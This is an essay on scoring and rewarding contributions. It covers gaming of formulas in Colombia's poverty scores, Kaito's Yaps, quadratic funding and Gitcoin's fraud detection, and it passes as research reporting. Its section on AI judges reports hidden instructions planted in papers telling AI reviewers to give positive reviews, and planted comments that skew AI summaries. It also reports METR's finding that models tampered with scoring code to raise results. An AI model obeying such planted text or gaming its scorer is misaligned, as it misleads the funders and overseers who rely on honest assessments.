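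Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any scoring rule in which better results never lower the score can discourage gaming, a simple weighted sum can too. So when no weighted sum works, a fund can't solve the problem by replacing its formula with a neural network that reads the same evidence. An AI judge would help only if it detected something hard to fake that the formula had missed.

Adding measures can discourage faking. If faking an hour of work takes 12 minutes per measure, and a fund uses five measures, faking them all takes as long as doing the work. That assumes people have to fake each measure separately, as when a restaurant buys good reviews from some people and visits from others. An AI agent that fabricates a volunteer's timesheets, testimonials and photographs in one go would defeat all the measures together.

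These models assume that people understand the rule and respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect what it measures. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace the perfectly rational applicant with a more realistic one.

### Kaito pays for posts

Kaito ran one of the largest public experiments in paying people based on an AI's score. It used points called Yaps to rate posts about crypto on X, formerly Twitter. The posts were closer to advertising than to a public good, but a language model judged them, the leaderboard was public, the rewards were valuable and anyone could take part.

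Lumiterra, a project with its own Kaito leaderboard, told its users that Kaito weighted reactions to a post by the reputation of the people reacting, and gave no points below a minimum. A language model also judged whether the post was insightful and original, and repeating buzzwords was not supposed to count. *KAITO Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards*, by Squiffs, says that people with high scores could receive tokens and other perks from projects that wanted attention. The points also counted towards votes on Kaito's platform for launching new projects.

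People soon looked for shortcuts. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* reported users' claims that a few accounts had earned hundreds of points by writing the word "reply" over and over. In a later, more specific case, ChainCatcher described an account with fewer than 1,000 followers that had replied to over 500 posts about Sei, a blockchain, in one month. Most of the replies were meaningless, yet the account reached the top fifty. ChainCatcher nevertheless took this as a sign that small accounts can succeed by writing high-quality posts.

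Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, admitted that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming", according to blocmates' *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content*. Kaito then required a minimum reputation, based on a user's points, influential followers and general presence on X. Like raising the bar, this would also exclude newcomers with something original to say, because they have no reputation yet.

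On 15 January 2026, X banned apps that pay people to post. Nikita Bier, its head of product, blamed the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). X cut off the apps' access to its data, and Kaito's token fell from $0.70 to $0.56 within minutes. Kaito closed Yaps the same day. Hu said an open rewards scheme was no longer viable, according to CoinDesk's *Kaito to sunset 'Yaps' as X cracks down on InfoFi apps* (2026).

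Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that bots produced 7.75 million posts about crypto on 9 January, an increase of 1,224 per cent, which implies a normal level of about 585,000. Spirkovski attributes the jump to apps that pay for posts. But the figure covers all bots and doesn't separate Kaito from its competitors. Kaito had also been paying for posts for months, so its rewards alone are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold jump.

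Nobody seems to deny that the spam existed, but Hu blamed it on AI tools and X's own payments to popular users, which give people a reason to post whether or not Kaito exists. Bier, who blamed the apps, and Hu each had an interest in blaming the other side, and both explanations could be partly true. A count of automated posts in the weeks after the ban would help separate the two explanations.

Kaito replaced Yaps with Kaito Studio, a marketing service that works with selected creators on X, YouTube and TikTok. By April 2026 it was also working with Polymarket, a prediction-market company, on markets where people bet on how much attention a topic will get, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Kaito After YAPS* (2026). BlockEden, which sells services to blockchain developers, thinks Kaito may now be in a stronger position. These markets could bring the spam back in another form, because anyone who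 bets that people will talk about a topic gains by paying people to talk about it.

### Colombia's poverty score

Poverty scores have a longer record than crypto points, and their rewards matter much more to the people involved. In the 1990s Colombia's government decided who could get subsidised health insurance by scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Interviewers asked about housing, utilities, education, income and household members, and a formula combined the answers. Families in towns and cities qualified with a score of 47 or less.

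Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people whom municipalities had interviewed between 1994 and 2003. The central government gave municipal officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys in which people had nothing to gain from their answers showed no such gap, so it probably didn't come from the economy or the true distribution of poverty.

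The economists then found about 415,000 people in families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Some 97 per cent of these people had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. Officials had interviewed 91 per cent of the 415,000 after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor had signed off on all the interviews.

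In most cases, the recorded score matched the one the formula gives for the recorded answers. People who cheated had mostly changed the answers so that the computer would produce the score they wanted. An automated allocator has the same weakness, because it can calculate accurately from false evidence.

Camacho and Conover think that local politicians did much of this to win votes. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer. There is some evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, which could monitor officials. Individuals cheated too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding assets and even borrowing children. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of Colombia's national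 health and social security budget.

The cutoff probably made cheating worse. Moving from 48 to 47 could get a family health insurance, while moving from 60 to 50 got it nothing, so everyone who cheated had a reason to aim for a score just low enough to qualify. If a fund instead raised its payments gradually with the score, people would gain less from any one point, but everyone would have some reason to exaggerate.

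### A rule built to withstand gaming

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether a scoring rule could account for gaming in advance. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. The app imitated Kenya's digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan.

In some weeks the researchers paid people to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour found it twice as easy as those at the 10th percentile.

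Next the researchers offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. An ordinary statistical rule guessed from the three features that had predicted the characteristic best before anyone had a reason to change. The robust rule assumed that people would change their behaviour in response to the rule itself. In the model, a person whose natural level of some behaviour is x moves to

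x + b/c

where b is what the rule pays for each extra unit and c measures how quickly the behaviour becomes costly to change. The robust rule chooses the values of b that give the smallest error after everyone has moved.

For income, the ordinary rule took away 0.395 cents for each text a person sent and paid 0.625 cents for each call they made. The estimated values of c were 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, so the typical person would send about 11 fewer texts and make about one more call. The robust rule barely changed the payment for calls but cut the penalty for texts to 0.107 cents, so the typical person would send only about 3 fewer. The researchers could adjust for the change if everyone dropped 11 texts, but some people drop many more than others, which makes texts a poor guide to income.

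The table shows the typical error across all the characteristics the researchers tested. The error is the gap between what a person received and what the researchers would have paid based on the person's actual characteristic.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, with the formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, with the formula public | $4.64 | $4.13 |

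Publishing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23 per cent. The published robust formula's error was only 9.3 per cent higher than the secret ordinary formula's. When people had no reason to game the score, the robust formula was only about 2 per cent less accurate than the ordinary one. However, for income alone, the robust formula's advantage could have been due to chance. Phone use also explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in people's incomes, and even the robust formula's typical error was about as large as its average payment.

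The more common approach is to update an ordinary rule whenever people learn to game it. In the researchers' simulations, the updated rule did almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds of updates, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule.

A fund that rewards contributions would need to adapt the method, because the model treats every change in behaviour as a distortion. That makes sense for estimating income, which nobody can raise by sending fewer texts. But a fund is meant to change behaviour, and some of the easiest behaviours to increase, such as volunteering an extra hour at a food bank, may be real contributions. A rule that gives little weight to everything people can easily change would undervalue these contributions.

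### AI judges and the text they prefer

An AI judge adds another weakness, because applicants can write to suit its preferences as well as the criterion. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by AI. The models consistently preferred the AI's descriptions, and more strongly than human readers did. They included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, so the bias may differ in size in current models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing.

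This preference could matter a lot when an AI's marks are close together. In the British funding call that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the standard deviation was 0.82 for the human reviewers' marks and 0.29 for those from Google's Gemma model. Suppose AI polishing adds 0.3 to an application's mark. If the marks follow a bell curve, this would move an application from the middle into the top 36 per cent on the reviewers' scale, but into the top 15 per cent on Gemma's.

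Asking the model many times, whether by averaging ten marks or running a thousand comparisons as Stanford did, reduces random errors but doesn't change a consistent preference. Using several models could help if they favor different styles, but much less if they all favor the same one.

It is usually legitimate to polish an application, which may help people who write poorly in English, but not to plant text aimed at the AI judge. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, for example to give only positive reviews. One of the researchers defended this as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Nikkei didn't report how often the instructions worked. But an AI judge has to read material written by people who want its approval, and models can't yet reliably separate evidence from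 instructions. The risk is greatest where no human reads the application.

AI agents also game scores without anyone telling them to. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes raised their results on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring code. An agent working for an applicant might do something similar if its owner asked only for the highest possible score. The owner might never find out, and a fund would then struggle to decide whom to blame.

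### What research funders' tests leave out

Research funders disagree about how much to let AI do. The US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI in 2023. In 2025 it limited each researcher to six applications a year, partly because AI had made it easy to write many. UKRI told its assessors not to use generative AI in 2024, but it now plans to test AI on past applications. Stanford Impact Labs and La Caixa have people check their AI's recommendations, which CRANE did not do at first.

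Thelwall and colleagues' model and Stanford's system did about as well as some human reviewers, but the researchers tested them on old applications, whose writers expected human readers and had no reason to appeal to an AI. Similarly, in the first row of the Kenya table, the ordinary rule looked slightly better than the robust one, but its error was 27 per cent higher once people had a reason to game it and could see the formula.

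A funder could better estimate how much applicants game an AI scorer by telling one group that AI will score them and another that people will. It could then have both the AI and a human panel mark all the applications. If the AI's marks were higher in the first group and the panel's weren't, the difference would be a rough measure of gaming.

Some uses of AI are also harder to game than others. Stanford's system wrote its own literature review for each application, so it had some evidence that the applicant hadn't supplied. A model that reads only the application has nothing to compare it with. Funders are under pressure to choose this cheaper option because the number of applications is rising fast, and AI has probably helped applicants write them more than it has helped funders check them.

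### Secret or public criteria

The results from Kenya and Colombia seem to support keeping scoring formulas secret. Publishing the ordinary formula in Kenya increased its error by 23 per cent, and in Colombia suspicious scores became much more common once officials had the formula.

But keeping a rule secret may not work, because outsiders can often work it out from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 from it in one day and disappeared. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy also helps insiders, who know how the system works while everyone else has to guess. Colombia's central government gave the formula to the officials who ran the interviews, who were the people best placed to misuse it.

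Keeping the formula from officials changed how they used the scheme to win votes but didn't stop them. Before they had it, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, at a time when many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. In the published article, Camacho and Conover (2011) call this strategic and reserve the word "corrupt" for what officials did once they had the formula.

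Secrecy also makes it harder for a fund to encourage contributions. When Björkegren and colleagues told people what the app was looking for but not how it decided, about 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the formula rewarded. When people could see the formula, about 75 per cent matched what it rewarded. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the pattern suggests that people can't follow a formula without seeing it.

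That result may be too pessimistic about funds that publish the criterion but keep the formula secret. Participants in Nairobi could not become high earners by the following week, so they could only guess which phone habits would make them look like high earners, but someone who hears that a fund rewards visits to elderly neighbours knows what to do. The fund could explain what counts in plain words and give examples, without publishing the weights or the AI model. Publishing the model would be the riskiest, because applicants could test many drafts on it and submit the one that scored highest.

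Under this compromise, rejected applicants can't check the calculation. A public formula would let them find errors and would help outsiders catch cheats. Camacho and Conover had Colombia's formula, so they could recalculate millions of scores from the recorded answers. They found four municipalities with whole-number scores that the formula could never have produced. A fund could get some of the same benefit by publishing its formula after each round and changing it before the next one. Applicants could then check their scores, but they would know less about what the fund would reward in the next round. Optimism did something close to this by accident when it chose its scoring algorithms in March for work done in February.

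## Who decides what counts, and how can the decision be captured?

People who can change the rule, the evidence or the judge have an easier way to increase their rewards than gaming a score under someone else's rule, and they may never do anything that looks like cheating. The board of a software fund, for example, might decide that maintenance counts for more than teaching because its members sincerely believe it, or because they all maintain software and would benefit.

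### Five points of control

Five jobs in a system that rewards contribution give somebody influence over who gets paid.

| Job | What a dishonest holder could gain | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criterion | More credit for their own kind of work | Recalculate past awards under the old criterion and see who gained from the change |
| Picking the data | Records that include friends' work and miss rivals' work | Compare the records with an independent survey |
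| Supplying the model | A judge that prefers their clients, and that the fund cannot easily replace | Run the same cases through another model |
| Voting | Money for their own projects or district | Compare the voters with the population, and look for accounts that vote alike |
| Hearing appeals | Protection for their own earlier decisions | Check whether the same people made the first decision, and how often appeals succeed |

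Most of these checks need records that outsiders rarely have. Camacho and Conover could recalculate Colombia's poverty scores only because they had both the formula and the families' answers.

One person can do nearly all five jobs. In *Citizen Grants GCP* (2025), Porton asked Gitcoin's community for $4,000 to build an early version of the app that values each user as a share of the world's GDP. GPT-5 would set everyone's pay each week. Porton would write the instructions, run the account and hear appeals at first, then automate the appeals later. A forum member asked for public explanations, an independent audit and a permanent way to appeal to the community, and Porton welcomed all three.

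The plan also shows how a penalty can give power to outsiders. Porton would not ban people whose web pages overpraise them, because an enemy could write the praise to get them banned. The app would lower their score instead, but an enemy could cause that in the same way.

Changing the AI model can change the outcome even when nobody means to favour anyone. Suppose two people rate two projects out of 10. They give a library 10 and 3, and a park 6 and 6. The library wins on total points, 13 to 12, but the park wins if the goal is to make the less happy person as happy as possible, because its lowest rating is 6 and the library's is 3. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave 1,200 such conflicts, each with five options, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

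When the request didn't say who should choose the rule, each model recommended an option more than 93 per cent of the time instead of asking. When users told the models to choose, the models always did, but they differed in how often their choices matched each rule. All three applied either rule perfectly when Du named it. A fund that swaps one model for another without naming a rule may therefore change its criterion by accident. This is easy to avoid, because when users said they wanted to keep the choice, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked.

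AI can also write the rule itself. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) describes using language models to design rules for dividing public budgets and testing them on more than 600 real votes. The new rules generally gave voters more of what they wanted than existing rules did, and were about as fair. But someone still had to set the criteria by defining "more" and "fair" before a model could improve on either.

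### Residents as deciders

A city can keep a small group from controlling the money by letting everyone vote. In participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, residents propose projects and vote on which to fund. Europe had more than 5,000 such schemes by 2019, according to *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025).

Few people usually take part. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people, or 12 per cent, voted in the Swiss city of Aarau in 2023. People who struggle with digital tools, take little interest in politics or distrust institutions are more likely to stay away. Organised groups also have an advantage. A sports club can ask all its members to vote for a new pitch, while the people who would each benefit a little from a safer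 crossing may never have met.

The counting rule can make this worse. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose a town has 100,000 to spend, with 60 voters in the north and 40 in the south. Each side has ten projects costing 10,000 each, and everyone votes for all ten on their own side. Every northern project gets 60 votes and every southern one gets 40, so the whole budget goes to the north.

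In 2021, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced an alternative called the Method of Equal Shares, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). It divides the budget equally among voters as imaginary money, 1,000 each in this town. A project wins only if its supporters can pay for it together, and the project that costs its supporters least per person is chosen first. Supporters who don't have enough left for an equal share pay what they have, and the others cover the rest.

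| | Northern projects | Southern projects |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of each | 60 | 40 |
| Funded by counting votes | 10 | 0 |
| Supporters' imaginary money | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost of one project per supporter | 166.67 | 250 |
| Funded by Equal Shares | 6 | 4 |

If only 20 southerners vote, each of the 80 voters gets 1,250, which pays for seven northern projects and two southern ones, with 5,000 left on each side. To use up the remainder, cities often rerun the method with slightly more imaginary money for each voter, stopping before it exceeds the budget. The northerners can then afford an eighth project before the southerners can afford a third, so the city funds eight northern projects and two southern ones. The method protects minority voters but doesn't account for people who don't vote.

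The rule for spending the remainder matters because the Method of Equal Shares on its own spends an average of only 45 per cent of the budget in real elections, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024).

### Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, in April 2023. Aarau followed in June.

| | Wieliczka | Aarau |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty | 50,000 francs |
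| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 |
| Funded by Equal Shares | 30 | 17 |
| Vote-counting would have funded | 23 | 7 |

In Wieliczka, 18 per cent of voters got none of the projects they had chosen. Funding the projects with the most votes would have left 28 per cent with none and the south of the municipality without any, according to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023). Some of the researchers who made this comparison had helped invent the method Wieliczka used, but they published the calculation for anyone to check. Supporters of one losing project could see that they had 49,998 złoty left for a project that cost 50,000.

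Proportional rules tend to drop expensive projects that many people like. A third of Aarau's voters chose a "paradise" for wild bees, making it the third most popular project, but it would have taken 40 per cent of the budget and it lost to several cheaper ones. Five districts got more projects than they would have under vote-counting, and none got fewer. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) found the same pattern in past elections, where the method was likely to drop some of the four most popular projects.

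Other evidence suggests that giving up some total satisfaction for fairness is usually worthwhile. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recounted 35 votes using Equal Shares and found it better on every measure of fairness studied, with a small loss in total satisfaction. In a survey after Aarau's vote, respondents preferred the method and thought it fairer, even when their own projects lost. But only 808 people answered, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

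These comparisons start with the projects on the ballot, when much has already been decided. Aarau's residents proposed 161 ideas, and 33 reached the vote. Whoever makes such cuts has more influence over the result than any voter, and no counting rule can select a project that isn't on the ballot. People who organise voters also have influence. Half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, as one would expect if many of them came because a neighbour or a club had asked them to.

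### AI votes for people who stay at home

Some researchers think AI could represent people who don't vote. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models the survey answers of voters in Aarau and had them fill in ballots on the voters' behalf. The models' choices matched the voters' own only 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent in US presidential elections, which have two main candidates.

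AI and human ballots differed much more than the winning projects they produced. When Equal Shares or a similar rule counted the AI ballots, the results agreed with the human results about 70 per cent of the time, well above the figure for vote-counting. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules protect a city against AI's mistakes. Another explanation is that Equal Shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, so most of them win whoever votes. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of Aarau's voters, 84 per cent of the winners stayed the same, and results that change so little can also hide bad AI ballots.

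The models in that study are now old. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model could predict how nearly 11,000 Americans had voted in three presidential elections. Claude was right more than 80 per cent of the time in each election, but it predicted a gap between men's and women's votes about three times as large as the real one. Asking it five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for over 99 per cent of people.

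Which voters Claude misrepresented depended on what the researchers told it about each one. Removing the voter's gender cut the largest error for men or women by 42 per cent. But when they removed race, Claude's estimate of Black voters' support for the Democrats went from within 1 point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. When the researchers told Claude not to under-represent racial communities, its largest error for any racial group in the 2020 election rose from about 12 points to 26.

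Qi and colleagues could find these errors because they knew how each person had voted. No such record exists for people who did not vote, so a city that used AI to represent them could not check the AI's ballots against real ones.

AI could also help people take part without replacing them, for example by summarising what a group thinks, but this creates another opening for capture. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied attackers who plant instructions in the comments a model reads, in order to amplify one opinion, suppress another or redirect the consensus. A faction that cannot win a vote could try to skew the summary this way.

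### Donors as deciders

A vote does not show how much someone cares. Quadratic funding tries to solve this by letting people donate to the projects they value and having a sponsor top up the donations. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that each project should receive

(Σ√c)²

where c is one person's donation and the sum runs over all donors. If one person gives 100, the project receives (√100)² = 100, so the sponsor adds nothing. If 100 people give 1 each, it receives (100 × 1)² = 10,000, and the sponsor adds 9,900.

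The formula addresses the problem that a donor to a public good pays the whole cost of a gift but gets only a small part of the benefit. If 100 people give $1 each, a small extra gift from one of them raises the project's funding by about 100 times as much. That person will want to give more as long as each extra dollar for the project is worth more than a cent to them. When an extra dollar is worth exactly a cent to each of the 100 people, it is worth a dollar to them in total, which is what it costs. Buterin and colleagues proved that the formula leads to the best level of funding if each donor acts alone and ignores the sponsor's costs.

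They also assumed that the sponsor can tell donors apart. If it can't, one person can split 100 among 100 fake identities and turn it into 10,000. Few sponsors could afford the full formula, so Buterin and colleagues also describe a weaker version, in which a project receives α times the formula's amount plus 1 − α times the plain donations. The table uses α = 0.1.

| Who gives the 100 | Full formula | One-tenth version |
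|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 100 |
| 100 people | 10,000 | 1,090 |
| One person with 100 accounts | 10,000 | 1,090 |

Real people can collude too. Suppose 100 people each give 1,000 to a sham project under the one-tenth version and divide the proceeds. Counting only the formula's part, the project receives 1,000,000, so each person gets 10,000 back, a profit of 9,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing still receives 9,801, which is 801 more profit. Buterin and colleagues therefore expect large conspiracies to collapse unless the members can watch one another, though this incentive to cheat doesn't arise when one person controls all 100 accounts.

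Quadratic voting has the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes at several blockchain organisations under quadratic voting rules. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker could have matched all the honest votes with an average of $74,900 by spreading the money across many wallets. In a single wallet, the same money would have bought 0.38 per cent of the votes needed. The estimate assumes that honest voters would not respond to the attack.

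### What Gitcoin found

Gitcoin has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019. The pool of matching money is limited, so fake donors to one project take money from others. In Round 14, in 2022, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors as fake and stopped their donations from attracting matching money. Otherwise, about $879,000 would have gone to the wrong projects, according to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*. Many of the people behind the fake donors used several accounts because they hoped projects would later give free tokens to their donors, not because they wanted to steal from the pool.

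Gitcoin's staff also had people check random samples of accounts, which gave an estimate of how many fakes there really were.

| Round | Estimated share of fake donors | Accounts flagged | Flagged, as a share of estimated fakes | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 853 | 83% | 1,400 |
| 12 | 16.4% | 8,100 | 170% | 6,000 |
| 13 | 14.1% | 2,071 | 84% | 12,000 |
| 14 | 22.1% | 16,073 | 162% | 3,000 |

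In Round 14, about 9,900 accounts were estimated to be fake, so at least 6,000 of the flagged accounts probably belonged to honest donors. Gitcoin partly blamed a cut in human checks, which had saved it at least $10,000. That explanation is doubtful because Round 12 had twice as many checks and still flagged too many accounts by a similar margin, while Round 11 had fewer than half as many and flagged too few. The number of flags rose and fell much more sharply than the estimated number of fakes, so the detection rules probably mattered more.

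The other countermeasures involve similar trade-offs. Gitcoin first asked donors to verify accounts elsewhere, and gave more weight to those who did. This favours people with the time and documents to prove who they are. Later methods looked at how people donate. Multiplying out the formula shows why this can work:

(Σ√c)² = Σc + 2 × Σ√(c₁ × c₂)

where the last sum runs over every pair of donors to the project. The sponsor's money therefore comes entirely from pairs. The 100 fake accounts form 4,950 pairs, each worth 2, which gives the 9,900. Gitcoin could limit how much any pair earns, and this cut the dominance of the largest groups by 20 to 30 per cent, according to dwddao and colleagues. A newer method, cluster matching, finds donors who behave alike and gives less matching money when they agree with one another than when strangers do.

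Neither method can tell a person with 100 accounts from a village where 100 people support the same clinic and school. Dwddao and colleagues ask whether a fund should penalise coordinated groups at all, since public goods often need coordination. They found that none of the methods tried so far is clearly best. Owocki (2026) warns in *AI Agents and Public Goods* that AI agents can invent convincing people with fake histories, which will probably make the problem harder.

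Even if a reward system caught every fake account, people would still have to settle who decides what counts as a contribution. Gitcoin's reviewers disagreed about what counts as open source, whether a project could reward its donors, and whether a well-funded project should still qualify. They also worried that a large community with good marketing could win money regardless of the public value of its work.

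### The state as decider

A government can do all five jobs itself. China has never had one national score for every citizen, though many people outside the country imagine that its government does these jobs through one. Its 2014 social credit plan led to a patchwork of court blacklists, company ratings and separate experiments by some local governments.

Suining, a county in eastern China, began one of the first social credit experiments in 2010. *China's Social Credit System* (Creemers, 2018) describes how residents started with 1,000 points and lost 50 for drink-driving, 35 for having a child without permission and 30 to 50 for failing to repay a loan. The county then sorted people into four classes, and the top class got preference for jobs. Chinese state media compared the scheme to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation.

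The best-known scheme began in 2014 in Rongcheng, a coastal city, and gave each adult 1,000 points. Simina Mistreanu reported in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018) that residents lost 5 points for a traffic ticket. They could earn 30 for an award from the city, such as one for heroism or for looking after family in hard circumstances, and 5 for an award from a city department. Volunteering and giving to charity also earned points. People with top ratings could rent public bicycles without a deposit and got about $50 off their winter heating.

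Under these rules, officials set the value of an award and also chose who received it, so a resident might earn nothing for good work that no official noticed. Local groups could also add criteria, and one neighbourhood introduced penalties for illegally spreading religion and for defaming people online. An outsider could check that a resident's score was added up correctly, but not whether the awards had gone to the right people.

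The effects on behaviour are hard to judge. One resident told Mistreanu that drivers had begun stopping at pedestrian crossings, at first to avoid losing points and then out of habit. This is one anecdote, from a city where criticising the scheme could be risky. Genia Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed 2,209 internet users across China and found that 80 per cent approved of social credit, though they too may have been wary of criticising it. Haili Li and Kostka (2022), in *Accepting but not engaging with it*, found that people tended to approve of local schemes but rarely took an active part.

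The central government has since narrowed what cities may do. In 2019 a senior planning official, Lian Weiliang, said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. In December 2020 the government told local authorities that penalties needed a basis in law. Rongcheng later made its score voluntary and used it mainly for rewards. The main limit on the city's power therefore came from the central government, and residents had no vote that could have imposed it.

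Points schemes have also spread in rural China, where the agriculture ministry began promoting them nationally in 2020. Villagers typically earn points for tidy yards, volunteering and attending village meetings, and exchange them at a "points supermarket" for goods such as soap and washing powder. Since the rewards are small, a low score does little harm. But in Youxiqiao, a model village in Hunan province, points also affect a household's share of the profits from the village's collective business. Village leaders there could use the points for attending meetings to reward people who turn up to support them.

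### Members as deciders

Online communities have tried to avoid a central judge by having an algorithm combine members' opinions of one another. Dandelion Mané and William Chargin started SourceCred, a free program for doing this, in 2018. It collects members' posts, code and comments and links each one to its author and to the people who liked or cited it. An algorithm similar to the one Google first used to rank web pages then passes credit, called Cred, along these links, and the community pays members according to their Cred. MakerDAO, which runs a digital currency tied to the dollar, used SourceCred to pay people for contributing to its forum.

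Likes are easy to fake, so SourceCred's default settings for forums weighted them by the forum's own trust levels. A like from a brand-new account counted for 0, from a basic member 0.1, from a regular 1 and from a leader 1.25. Suppose three regulars each write 20 posts and like all of one another's. Their 120 likes create 120 points. If a newcomer writes a guide that helps 200 basic members, and they all like it, their likes create only 20 points. The setting blocks fake accounts but also gives established members much more say over who gets paid, and forum staff choose the leaders.

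There is little evidence on how well this worked. It consists mostly of members' own accounts, with no comparison to similar forums that did not pay. Development of SourceCred has largely stopped.

The design also kept a central judge, because someone had to set the weights for likes, posts and code. SourceCred recalculated everyone's past Cred whenever the weights changed, and one of its payment options then made up the difference to people it had underpaid. This let a community correct old mistakes, such as ignoring the people who wrote its documentation. But a member who persuaded the maintainers to raise the weight of forum likes could also collect more money for old posts.

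## What happens to people the system judges undeserving?

People with low SourceCred scores got small payments from an online forum and usually had another income. A low score does far more damage when an institution uses it to decide who gets health insurance or the money they live on.

A reward turns into a penalty once people depend on it. If a fund starts paying $100 a week to anyone who volunteers, people who don't volunteer are no worse off than before. If a government already pays unemployed people $100 a week and begins to require volunteering in return, the incentive is the same, but anyone who fails the government's test loses money they were spending on food.

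Mistakes also do more harm. The fund could pay a wrongly rejected volunteer a few months late with few consequences, but if someone is evicted because their benefits were wrongly stopped, back pay won't undo the eviction. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who applied for Australia's unemployment payment in June 2025. The authorities granted it on 21 July and cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed on a plan for finding work within 28 days of an interview. A tribunal ruled on his case almost a year after that.

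### A million checks a month

Suppose an agency uses software to check whether each of a million people met a condition every month, and the software is right 99 per cent of the time. It will be wrong about 10,000 people a month. If 950,000 of the million met the condition, and the software is equally accurate for everyone, it will wrongly judge that 9,500 people failed the condition and that 500 people met it.

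| | Software passes them | Software fails them |
|---|---|---|
| Met the condition | 940,500 | 9,500 |
| Did not meet it | 500 | 49,500 |

Of the 59,000 people the software fails, about one in six had met the agency's condition. That share rises as more people meet the condition. If 99 per cent of the million did, the software would fail 9,900 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly.

If errors were random, about 11 per cent of people who met the condition every month would be wrongly failed at least once in a year. The errors probably affect the same people repeatedly, however, such as those whose employers keep poor records. Fewer people would then be wrongly failed, but a system that gets harsher with each failure would treat them as persistent offenders. The agency could reduce annual wrongful failures from 114,000 to 19,000 by checking twice a year instead of monthly.

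How sure should an agency be before it stops someone's money? Suppose that cutting off a person who complied does k times as much harm as paying a person who didn't, and that p is the probability that someone who failed the check really broke the rule. Stopping the money does less harm than paying it only if

p > k/(k + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agency needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrongful cut-off is ten times as bad, it needs to be 91 per cent sure. In the table p is 49,500 out of 59,000, or 84 per cent, so under the second standard failing a 99 per cent accurate check would justify a phone call but not a cancellation. Someone has to choose k, the number of times worse a wrongful cut-off is, even if the software improves.

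### Australia's activity points

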